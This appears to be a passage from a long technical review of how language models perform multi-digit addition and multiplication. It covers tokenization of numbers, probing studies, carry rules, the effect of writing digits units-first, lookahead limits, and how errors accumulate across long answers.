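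The best five of 180 runs show what a network can learn, but not how often it learns it, so digit answers may still have an advantage in reliability. Any such advantage wouldn't be because a single pass is too short for the task, since digit-to-whole models with only four layers reached 0.998 and 1.000.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

To test the minimal computation hypothesis, Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. Each probe predicted one digit of the sum from the activations after one of the four layers. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

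In least-significant-first order, the probes could recover the units digit in both kinds of model with digit answers, but could hardly recover the tens or hundreds digit. At the last layer, the simplest probes got the tens digit right 11% of the time in digit-to-digit models and 12% in whole-to-digit models. For the hundreds digit, they were right 10% and 18% of the time, respectively. In models with whole-number answers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, although simple probes had some trouble with the units digit in whole-to-whole models.

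The result for whole-number answers was almost certain in advance, because the activations at the equals sign must contain the whole sum for the model to produce 578 directly from them. The result for digit answers is more informative. A model with enough capacity to find the whole sum in one pass could have done so and then written it out, but the models apparently computed the tens and hundreds in later passes. This is fairly direct evidence that digit-by-digit output can spread a calculation over several passes, even when one would be enough. However, a failed probe shows only that the probe couldn't find the information in a readable form, so the information may still be there.

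Baeumel and colleagues make too strong a claim when they explain this by saying that training gives the model no reward for already knowing the other digits while it produces the first. Later passes use the activations at the equals sign through attention, so during training an error in the second digit also changes how the model computes those activations.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much this matters by cutting off the part of the training signal that flows back to earlier positions. In one task, a two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers. It usually has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sines, and add them up. The efficient method is to calculate each sine when its number appears and store it in case it's needed. When the sum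 was required one time in ten, ordinary training brought the error down to 0.016. With the signal to earlier positions cut off, the error stayed at 0.97, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

Training can therefore reward preparation that only helps later. Wu and colleagues found little sign of such preparation when GPT-2, a small early language model, processed ordinary text, but more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the addition experiment, preparation would have brought little benefit, because the model has another four layers to work out the tens digit when it is due.

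### Most-significant-first order

When a sum is written from left to right, its first digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, but 347 + 253 is 600 because the units carry into the tens and the tens carry into the hundreds. The loss on the first pass still covers only the hundreds digit, but the model can't reliably predict that digit without using the lower columns.

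Baeumel and colleagues repeated the probes on models trained in this order, and later digits became easier to read:

| Model | Second digit, least-significant-first | Second digit, most-significant-first | Third digit, least-significant-first | Third digit, most-significant-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-to-digit | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole-to-digit | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues explain the rise with Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis, the idea that information a model needs now may also be useful later. The model needs the carry to write the hundreds digit, and the carry also gives some information about the tens digit. They suggest that a model may learn this lookahead incompletely because training rewards only the digit it is currently writing.

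If the last two columns carry into the hundreds, the tens digit of the sum is more likely to be low, and if they don't, it is more likely to be high. By a rough calculation, a probe that used only the carry to pick the most likely digit would be right about 19% of the time. The 29% for digit-to-digit models is higher, but not by much, so these models seem to compute little beyond what the first digit requires.

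The whole-to-digit models don't fit the hypothesis nearly as well. The probes recovered their second digit 69% of the time and their third 56%, far more than a carry could explain, so these models had computed much of the sum before writing any of it. Both kinds of model write the same three digits and have the same losses, so the difference in how much they compute in advance must come from the input tokens. Perhaps calculating the whole sum is easier for a model that reads 347 as one symbol than picking out the hundreds and a carry.

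### Separate circuits for each digit

Larger models that write three digits at once also seem to calculate each digit separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched the models' feed-forward networks for "circuits", groups of neurons that each handle one column of a sum. They used sums without carries and studied two versions of Llama 3 and one of OLMo 2. All three models represent each number up to 999 as a single token.

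They first scored each neuron on how well its activation distinguished different additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then tested the high-scoring neurons by copying activations from one problem into another. Suppose a model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and its units circuit receives the activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit handles only the units, the answer should change to 573, and it often did.

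In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, transplants into the units, tens and hundreds circuits changed the answer in exactly the expected way in 51%, 33% and 68.5% of additions, respectively. Answers that mixed up other digits gained much less probability. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The three circuits together contained about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the layers studied in the 8-billion model.

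Carries seem to come from somewhere other than the units activations. When the researchers transplanted the units activations from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the new units column, 7 + 5, should have carried a 1 into the tens. But the probability of 572, which has the new units digit without the carry, rose much more than the probability of 582, which has both.

In Gemma 2, which uses digit tokens, the researchers instead found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, which the model was about to write, a smaller one for the tens digit that faded after a few layers, and none for the units digit. They suggest that the tens circuit checks for a carry. This pattern matches results from the small digit-to-digit models and other evidence that large models look only about one digit ahead.

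The contrast between Gemma 2 and the other models fits the claim that output tokens shape the calculation, but these models also differ in their input tokens, training data and architecture. Separate circuits also allow Llama 3 to add the hundreds, tens and units in parallel in the same layers, so it can produce a three-digit answer in a single pass. It got every carry-free test sum right. Writing the digits one at a time would give it more serial depth, but carry-free sums don't require this because their columns don't affect one another.

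Papers that compare models often ignore this difference in what a model must compute in one pass. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that 83 compared models with single-digit tokens to models with multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

### Numbers without digits

Whole-number answers may be hard to learn for a reason other than coarse feedback. Fu and colleagues also trained their models to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit chunks, and training succeeded with both seeds and both training methods they tried. Each chunk of the answer was still a choice among 1,000 tokens with a single loss, like the whole sum in the short task. Coarse feedback therefore doesn't make training unreliable by itself.

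Their explanation is that chunks force a model to learn how numbers wrap around. If the last chunks of two numbers are 900 and 200, the last chunk of the sum is 100, and 1 carries to the next chunk. The model therefore has to treat its tokens as positions on a cycle of 1,000, which it can build from shorter cycles, such as odd and even or the ten possible last digits. When sums stop at 999, nothing wraps around. The 1,000 tokens are then just symbols related by addition facts, and nothing in the data shows that 347 and 547 end in the same digit. Models trained from different seeds then represent numbers in different ways, some of which don't work on new problems.

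The nine-digit task differs from the short task in other ways, which makes the two harder to compare. It has a practically unlimited supply of problems, while the short task repeated the same roughly 500,000 problems about 1,000 times, which makes memorization more likely. Long answers also take several passes to generate.

Still, this explanation fits the table of best runs better than the training-signal explanation does. A digit-to-whole model sees digits in the question, and a whole-to-digit model has to produce digits that wrap around at ten. Only a whole-to-whole model never encounters a digit, and only it did clearly worse than the others. If coarse feedback on the answer were the main obstacle, digit-to-whole models should have done badly too. However, neither research group made this comparison, and the training curves at the lower learning rate favor the training-signal explanation.

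The whole-to-whole models' mistakes suggest the same thing. They got the hundreds digit right 96% of the time, the tens 92% and the units only 86%. A model that had learned each number's approximate size, but not its decimal structure, would make such errors. Baeumel and colleagues also tried probes for a circular arrangement of digits, which failed on these models. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on the vectors that represent number tokens in their models. It identified the last digit 84% of the time when the model was trained on nine-digit sums, but only 11% when it was trained on three-digit sums.

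### Can coarse feedback explain the averages?

Finer feedback does not seem to explain why digit tokens are better at averaging. Kreitner and colleagues gave each of BitTokens' 64 bits an equally weighted loss, which is feedback at least as fine, yet BitTokens scored little more than half as much as digit tokens. FoNE is a closer comparison because it has one loss per decimal digit, as digit tokens do, but predicts all the digits in one pass. It scored even lower than BitTokens, though its weakness at division may be part of the reason.

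On averages, three-digit chunks scored highest of the four even though they give the coarsest feedback, so finer feedback didn't go with better results. On multiplication and division, scores did rise with finer feedback from chunks to digit tokens to BitTokens, but FoNE scored below all three.

Scoring a number bit by bit can give more partial credit to an answer that is further off. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of 7, which is 0111 in binary. A model that answers 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while one that answers 3 (0011) gets only one wrong, although 8 is closer to 7. Such feedback might be a poor guide when a model can only roughly estimate the answer. But a model using BitTokens still learned to multiply and divide almost perfectly, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure on averages.

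One version of the training-signal explanation is still possible. Digit tokens divide the loss into parts, but they also let the model see the correct earlier digits during training when it predicts the next one. If the average is 366, the model learns to produce the last 6 given that the answer begins with 36. A model using BitTokens or FoNE has to predict every part of the number without knowing the others. Seeing the earlier digits could make averages easier to learn, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the extra passes, since a model can only use the earlier digits if it runs again after they appear.

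A modified addition experiment could separate the effect of more losses from the effect of more forward passes. A whole-to-digit model would predict all three digits from the activations at the equals sign, with a loss for each digit. If it trained as reliably as a model that writes the digits one by one, the separate losses would be enough without the extra passes. FoNE's success with short additions suggests that it might train that reliably.

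## Long addition: whether earlier digits help with later ones

In three-digit addition, a model could compute the whole sum in a single pass, so earlier digits had little to contribute. Long sums are a better test because a carry can run through any number of columns. If a model writes the units digit first, it can use each written digit to work out the next carry, so the answer stores the intermediate results of a step-by-step calculation. In the usual order, the model has to write the first digit before any others, even though that digit may depend on the last column.

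### The carry rule

In one column of a sum, let *a* and *b* be the two digits to add, *r* the carry from the column on the right (0 or 1), and *c* the digit written underneath. The column carries a 1 to the left exactly when

*c* < *a* + *b*.

If the total *a* + *b* + *r* is below 10, the column doesn't carry, and *c* equals the total, which is at least *a* + *b*. If the total is 10 or more, the column carries, and *c* = *a* + *b* + *r* − 10. Since *r* is at most 1, *c* is then at most *a* + *b* − 9, which is less than *a* + *b*.

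A model that writes the units first therefore never has to write down a carry. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, make the same point: a correct answer digit and the two digits above it are enough to recover the next carry. For 4999 + 5001, the calculation runs as follows:

| Pass | Column | Digits to add | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Units | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1, because 0 < 10 |
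| 2 | Tens | 9 + 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1, because 0 < 9 |
| 3 | Hundreds | 9 + 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1, because 0 < 9 |
| 4 | Thousands | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1, because 0 < 9 |
| 5 | Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model writes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which is 10000 backwards. After the first pass, each pass needs at most five digits: the two in its own column, the two in the previous column, and the one it has just written. The same step works for numbers of any length. This is an iterative algorithm whose only stored state is the answer written so far.

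The written digit isn't always needed to tell whether a column carries, though. A column never carries if *a* + *b* is 8 or less, and always carries if it is 10 or more. The written digit is needed only when *a* + *b* is 9, in which case a 0 means the column carried and a 9 means it didn't. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so in random sums the written digit is needed in about one column in ten. In 4999 + 5001, it is needed in three of the four columns.

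### The same sum from left to right

In most-significant-first order, the answer to 4999 + 5001 begins with 1 if the thousands column carries and with 9 if it doesn't. The digits in the thousands, hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so whether the thousands column carries depends on the units column. Changing the second number to 5000 changes the answer from 10000 to 9999. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that, in general, any procedure that writes a sum from the left needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start.

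The first pass therefore does the hardest computation with the least serial depth. Once it has produced the 1, the remaining digits are easy. The 1 means that the thousands column carried, which is possible only if it received a carry from the hundreds column, so its digit is 0. The hundreds column must then have carried too, and the same reasoning applies through to the end of the number.

Earlier digits can thus help in this order too, but only by recording a result that the model already had to compute in the first pass. Outside a run of nines, they don't help with the next carry. In 347 + 231, for example, the second digit depends on whether the units column carries, and the 5 already written doesn't show whether it does.

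Determining a carry rarely requires looking many columns ahead. The chance that the next column leaves the carry undecided is one in ten, the chance that the next two do is one in 100, and so on. *Number Cookbook* (2024) concludes that digit order matters less than many researchers thought, since sums with long runs of undecided columns, such as 44445 + 55556, are very rare.

A network can also work out carries through a chain of nines without going one column at a time. It can add up all the columns in parallel, then, for each column, find the nearest one to the right that doesn't add up to 9 and check whether that one adds up to 10 or more. In principle, a few layers could do this for numbers of any reasonable length, but trained models may not work this way.

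### Training models to write the units first

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers (six layers, 10.6 million parameters) from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. With the answer's digits in the usual order, accuracy leveled off at about 87%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits reversed, the models went from failing to solving nearly every sum somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, and accuracy reached 99.97% with 10,000.

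Lee and colleagues explain that when an answer is written in reverse, each digit is a simple function of only the two digits above it and a carry. *RevOrder* (2024) builds on this idea with a special token that marks an answer as reversed, so that ordinary software can turn it around afterwards. According to the paper, the model works out at most one intermediate digit per step, however long the numbers are, and the method adds almost no tokens.

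A small network can learn three-digit addition in the usual order, even though these models got only 87% of the sums right. The small digit-to-digit models in the previous section solved every test sum in that order, although they had trained on about 51 million examples. By a rough calculation, a rule that checked only the next column and guessed whenever it added up to 9 would get about 91% of these sums right, so the models that scored 87% did worse than a crude shortcut. Reversed answers seem to make three-digit addition much faster to learn. However, the two formats differed in more than digit order, because Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at each end of the reversed problems only, and they had seen such markers improve accuracy.

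A correct reversed answer also doesn't prove that a model works column by column. When Lee and colleagues removed every 5 from the units position in the training data, the reversed-order model correctly answered 66% of sums with a 5 in that position, compared with 77% for the usual order. A model that had learned one procedure for all columns could have applied what it learned about 5s in other columns. The models also did badly on number lengths missing from the training data.

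*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in sums of four numbers below 1,000. Models that wrote the units digit first still learned the leading digits first during training. A model learning to pass carries from right to left should have learned the units digit first.

Kim and No provide better evidence that written digits can serve as memory. They studied masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, so they could change the order without retraining the model. A two-layer network trained on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers filled in one digit per pass, either from the units upwards or in the usual order for such models, with the most probable digit first.

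On 500 sums in which at least 28 consecutive columns each added up to 9, units-first order led to no mistakes and the usual order led to four. For a network whose training imitated the usual order, the counts were zero and 46, respectively. LLaDA-8B, a large diffusion model trained on ordinary text, failed on 17 of 200 such sums in the usual order and on none when it filled in the units first.

Both orders used the same network and the same number of passes, so extra computation can't explain the difference. It depended on whether the digits already written held the information needed for the next one. The typical mistake was to fill in the digit just above a run of nines before the run itself. The network trained to follow the usual order filled in that digit before any of the run 751 times, and got it wrong in 310 of those cases. The size of the effect may be different in ordinary language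 models, because diffusion models recompute the whole answer after every digit and can read it in both directions.

Asking a model to write the digits of a sum in reverse doesn't help if it hasn't been trained to do so. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Accuracy fell from 85.9% in the usual order to 56.9% in reverse, and an earlier version of the model fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. The two orders used different sums (384 in the usual order and 192 in reverse), and the scores combine answers with and without explicit reasoning, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. Reversing the answer makes the arithmetic simpler, but these models learned from text in which numbers run from left to right, and without further training the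 unfamiliar order evidently hurts accuracy more than the simpler arithmetic helps.

### How many columns ahead models look

Ordinary language models write sums from the left, so their accuracy depends on how far ahead they look for carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that they look about one digit ahead. The researchers propose that a model adds up the current column, checks whether the next one adds up to 10 or more, and guesses whether to carry if it adds up to 9. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens are 4 + 5 = 9, so the model may begin its answer with 3 instead of 4.

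Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which use one token per digit, were tested on 100 three-digit sums for each of five carry patterns. Both models had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens added up to 9, whether or not the units carried. Llama-3-8B, which writes numbers in three-digit chunks, had the same trouble with carries between chunks. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry into the first chunk starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. In sums like this, Llama-3-8B often got the last digit of the first chunk wrong.

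The overall scores fit the proposal less closely than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, but their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. A sum of 9 is the most common, occurring in 10% of random digit pairs, and guessing between the two possible first digits in those cases would give 95% accuracy overall. The measured scores ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a worked example. A model that scores 98.0% must get about four in five of the cases with a sum of 9 right, so it probably uses digits beyond the next column at least some of the time.

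Looking one column ahead becomes less useful when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and the next column isn't enough to determine it in 30% of random sums, compared with 10% for two numbers. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell with each added number, roughly as expected if they look only one column ahead. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may look further ahead.

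A single pass can account for digits much further ahead than it does in these models. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent design new attention heads and neurons and write them directly, without training, into two small Qwen2.5 models, which give each digit its own token. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts the modified models added numbers of up to 30 digits in the usual order, without reasoning tokens, and got all 3,000 test sums right. Before modification, the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) got at most 2% right from 17 digits onwards.

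Ordinary fine-tuning didn't achieve this. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. It then solved 91.5% of sums within that range, 13.0% of those with 13 to 20 digits, and none of the longer ones. The usual short lookahead therefore seems to reflect what models learn from examples rather than a limit on what one pass can compute.

The modified models can still fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, with the exact number depending on the attempt. A run of five occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so the test was unlikely to expose the problem. A model that wrote the units first would not need to look ahead, because each pass would need only the carry from the previous column.

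### "AI-rithmetic"

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked larger models to add two random numbers of equal length and "write just the answer". Each model got 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes even at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which made mistakes only when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

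Most of the failures are misalignments or close carry errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, it might treat 555555 + 123456 as 5555550 + 123456. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model mishandled a carry from a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. For example, it might answer 392 instead of 402 to 147 + 255.

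| Model | Number tokens | Can reason before answering | Errors due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Three-digit chunks | Yes | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Three-digit chunks | No | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Three-digit chunks | Yes | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Digits | Yes | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Digits | Yes | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Digits | No | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all models, 9,347 answers had only a close carry error, 8,081 had only a misalignment, and 543 fitted both descriptions.

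A short lookahead would produce close carry errors, but the category also includes errors that a short lookahead doesn't explain. If a column contains 5 + 5 and receives no carry, its total is 10, and a model that looks one column ahead has all it needs to get the carry right. The figures therefore can't show how many errors came from looking too short a distance. Misalignment is a separate problem, which the digits already written do little to prevent. They show how many places the model has filled, but it still has to find the matching place in two long numbers.

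GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Other lengths leave a shorter chunk at the end, which makes the columns harder to align. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same pattern. The models with digit tokens did not show this pattern, although they misaligned numbers more often overall.

### How errors add up

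An answer with many digits offers many chances to fail. Bie and colleagues describe this with a simple model: at each close carry, the language model makes a mistake with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. If a sum has *n* close carries, the chance of getting all of them right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. With a 1% error rate on each, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 5%, it is 36%.

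| Digits in each number | Close carries | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 81.9% | 13.4% | below 0.01% |

To test the model, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and left out answers with other kinds of mistakes. They chose *p* for each language model to match its overall error rate, then checked where the first mistake occurred. If mistakes are independent, the chance of exactly *i* correct close carries before the first error is (1 − *p*)ⁱ × *p*. The results often came close to this pattern, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. Several language models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the right end of the number, where there are few columns left to check.

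A constant error rate means that getting 14 carries right doesn't make the 15th any easier. This follows from the carry rule when the model writes the most significant digit first, because the digits already written help with the next carry only inside a run of nines, and most runs are short. For most of a long sum, the model therefore solves separate small problems. It gets a new forward pass for each digit or chunk, but it doesn't build on its earlier results as it would if it wrote the units first.

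Errors could still accumulate if the model wrote the units first, since any step could go wrong. Each step would be simpler, which should lower *p*, but a wrong digit could also spoil the next carry. In the usual order, a wrong digit often leaves the later ones correct.

### Reasoning and newer models

Four of the six models in the table can write reasoning tokens before they answer, and they may do so out of sight even when told to write just the answer. Bie and colleagues call the models they tested frontier reasoning models but don't report the reasoning settings. The results for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B are therefore the clearest evidence about answer digits alone. The other four may have made some of their mistakes in the reasoning, where they can add from right to left.

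Newer models do much better when they reason. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave three of them 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning set to high:

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Eight of Gemini's 11 failures at 1,000 digits came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer, and nothing in their wrong answers showed that they were wrong. If all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were missed carries, it missed about three in 5,800 close carries, or 0.05%. The gap between that rate and the 2025 models' rate can't be attributed to digit-by-digit output, because GPT-6.1 Sol and the other two models could work through the sum before writing the answer.

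Tests without reasoning are harder to find for recent large models. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, ran Gemini 3 on 44 number tasks, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions. On the longer numbers, the model scored 63.4% with no reasoning tokens and 85.0% when it reasoned at length. On the shorter ones, reasoning lowered its score from 92.5% to 86.4%. The scores don't separate addition from the other tasks, but they suggest that direct answers were still unreliable for long numbers.

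Mohsenvand's own system reduces *p* to zero by using a small fine-tuned model to add one column at a time. The model takes a picture of the column's two digits and the incoming carry as input, and outputs their total. An ordinary program records the digit and the carry, then moves one column to the left. Only 242 pictures are possible, including those with blank cells, and the model gets all of them right. The system therefore adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the program works.

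This guarantee depends on hiding everything else from the model. An ordinary language model reads the whole question and all its earlier digits on every pass. Mohsenvand proves that when each step can also read earlier steps, no finite set of tests can rule out mistakes on longer inputs. A language model could therefore follow the carry rule on every sum tested and still fail on a longer one.

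## Long multiplication: when the written digits carry too little

A model that adds two long numbers starting from the units can recover each carry from the digit it has just written. Multiplication produces larger carries, which a single digit can't identify. Small models often fail to learn four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone, even when they write the units first. A model of the same size can learn it if its training includes the intermediate results, and after training it writes only the answer.

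### The column method

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the tens digits, and so on. Column *k* of the product adds up the products of all pairs of digits whose positions sum to *k*:

*s*ₖ = *a*₀*b*ₖ + *a*₁*b*ₖ₋₁ + … + *a*ₖ*b*₀

Digits beyond the left end of a number count as zero. The running total also includes the carry from the column on the right:

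*r*ₖ = *s*ₖ + ⌊*r*ₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The last digit of *r*ₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry into the next column. For 347 × 231 = 80157, the calculation runs as follows:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tens | 7×3 + 4×1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
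| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×3 + 3×1 | 29 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×3 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The running total in the thousands column is 20. The model writes 0 and must carry the 2 to the next column, but the 2 can't be recovered from the written 0 alone, because totals of 10 and 30 also end in 0. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but multiplying two three-digit numbers can produce a carry as high as 26, and multiplying two four-digit numbers can produce one as high as 35.

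The model therefore has to recompute the carry from lower columns on each pass. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that each digit of the answer depends on every digit product in its own column and the columns to its right.

The written digits can shorten this work a little. In the hundreds column, the digit products add up to 29 and the written digit is 1, so the incoming carry must end in 2, which means it could be 2 or 12. The tens column adds up to only 25, which rules out 12. For factors of up to ten digits, the sums of the last two columns and the last written digit are always enough to find the next carry. But the model still has to rebuild those sums, which appear nowhere in the answer. For the fourth digit of a four-digit multiplication, the shortcut takes nine digit products instead of ten.

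### Errors in the middle of the answer

Columns near the middle of a product contain the most digit products, and models make most of their mistakes there. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 multiplication problems with three- to five-digit numbers, using one token per digit. They report accuracy above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer, but about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing.

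The first and last digits of the product are easy because a model can find them from a few digits of the factors. The units digit of 347 × 231 depends only on 7 × 1, and rounding to 350 × 230 = 80,500 is enough to get the leading 8. No such shortcut exists for the 1 in the middle. Deng, Li and colleagues conclude that models learn a series of shortcuts rather than an algorithm. However, the pattern alone doesn't establish this, because a model that was gradually learning the column method might also master the first and last digits before the middle ones.

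Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) give accuracy for every digit in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, with the answer in either order:

| Position in the answer (0 = units) | Digit products in the column | Usual order | Units first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 91.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 13.4% | 11.9% |
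| 6 | 3 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the answer so that the model wrote the units digit first made almost no difference. Once the model got a digit wrong, its later passes had little useful information to work from. But even the tens digit, which followed a units digit that was always right, improved by less than four points.

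A further test, using multipliers with only two nonzero digits, showed that the model could multiply single digits but had trouble adding the results. With multipliers such as 30007, the two partial products overlap in only two columns. The model's accuracy in the usual order was 29% and 40% in those columns and at least 85% in all the others. With multipliers such as 00037, the partial products overlap in five columns, where accuracy ranged from 20% to 45%.

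The same weakness can show up when a model writes out its steps. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that correctly split 983 × 43 into six partial products, from 36000 down to 9. It then had to add all six in one step and wrote 43992 instead of 42269.

### When the order of the digits helps

With a one-digit multiplier, each column has a single digit product and the incoming carry is at most 8, so the written digit identifies that carry. In 347 × 8 = 2776, the tens column contains 4 × 8 = 32. The model wrote 7 in that column, so the carry from the units must have been 5, the total was 37, and 3 carries into the hundreds.

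Writing the units first helped, as this predicts, raising the one-layer model's accuracy from 85.3% to 99.3%. One of the model's attention heads attended mainly to the answer digits already written. But *Shattered Compositionality* found that models multiplying 40-digit numbers by a single digit learned the answer from both ends at once, whatever order they wrote it in.

For five-digit multipliers, reversing the answer was useless on its own. Qiu, Li and colleagues also needed more layers, which brought accuracy to 8.7%, and a larger share of easy problems in training, which brought it to 99.9%. In the easy problems, the multiplier had only one nonzero digit. The researchers then compared networks of different depths, apparently with the easy problems included throughout:

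| Layers | Five-digit factors, usual order | Five-digit factors, units first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

The four-layer results are good evidence that earlier passes can help with later ones. Both models had the same depth and wrote the same number of digits, but the units-first model solved nearly every problem and the other almost none. Qiu, Li and colleagues credit the written digits, which can narrow down the carry. The units-first model could also have read the lower columns' running totals from the activations of earlier passes, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

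### The last digit

General-purpose models write the units digit last, although it is the easiest to calculate. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested three older models on this digit in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*. They ran each problem 100 times with a random tenth of the network's activations switched off, and measured the model's confidence in the correct digit as the share of runs that produced it. They had the model write either the whole answer or only the last digit, after they had supplied all the correct digits before it.

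| Model, five-digit factors | First digit | Last digit after the model's own digits | Last digit after the correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Each figure is an average over only ten problems, but the increase also appeared for most other lengths. The last digit of a product depends only on the units digits of the two factors. In 592 × 392 = 232064, for example, it comes from 2 × 2. The increase may therefore not be refinement, even though better earlier digits led to a better last digit.

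In principle, the earlier digits do contain information about the last one. Dividing a number by 9 leaves the same remainder as dividing the sum of its digits by 9. The factors 592 and 392 leave remainders of 7 and 5, so their product must leave the same remainder as 7 × 5 = 35, which is 8. The digits 2, 3, 2, 0 and 6 add up to 13, so the last digit has to be 4. But this is far more work than multiplying the factors' last digits, 2 × 2, and Llama 2 is unlikely to be doing it.

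Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models react to errors in the preceding text. A network's activations can differ depending on whether that text is correct, and after a mistake the model may go on to make more. Research on newer models makes this plausible, although it concerns whole answers rather than digits. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier mistakes in a conversation could cause models to make errors even on problems where they were initially confident. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B did much worse on a number puzzle after seeing a wrong draft, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Some other models partly recovered.

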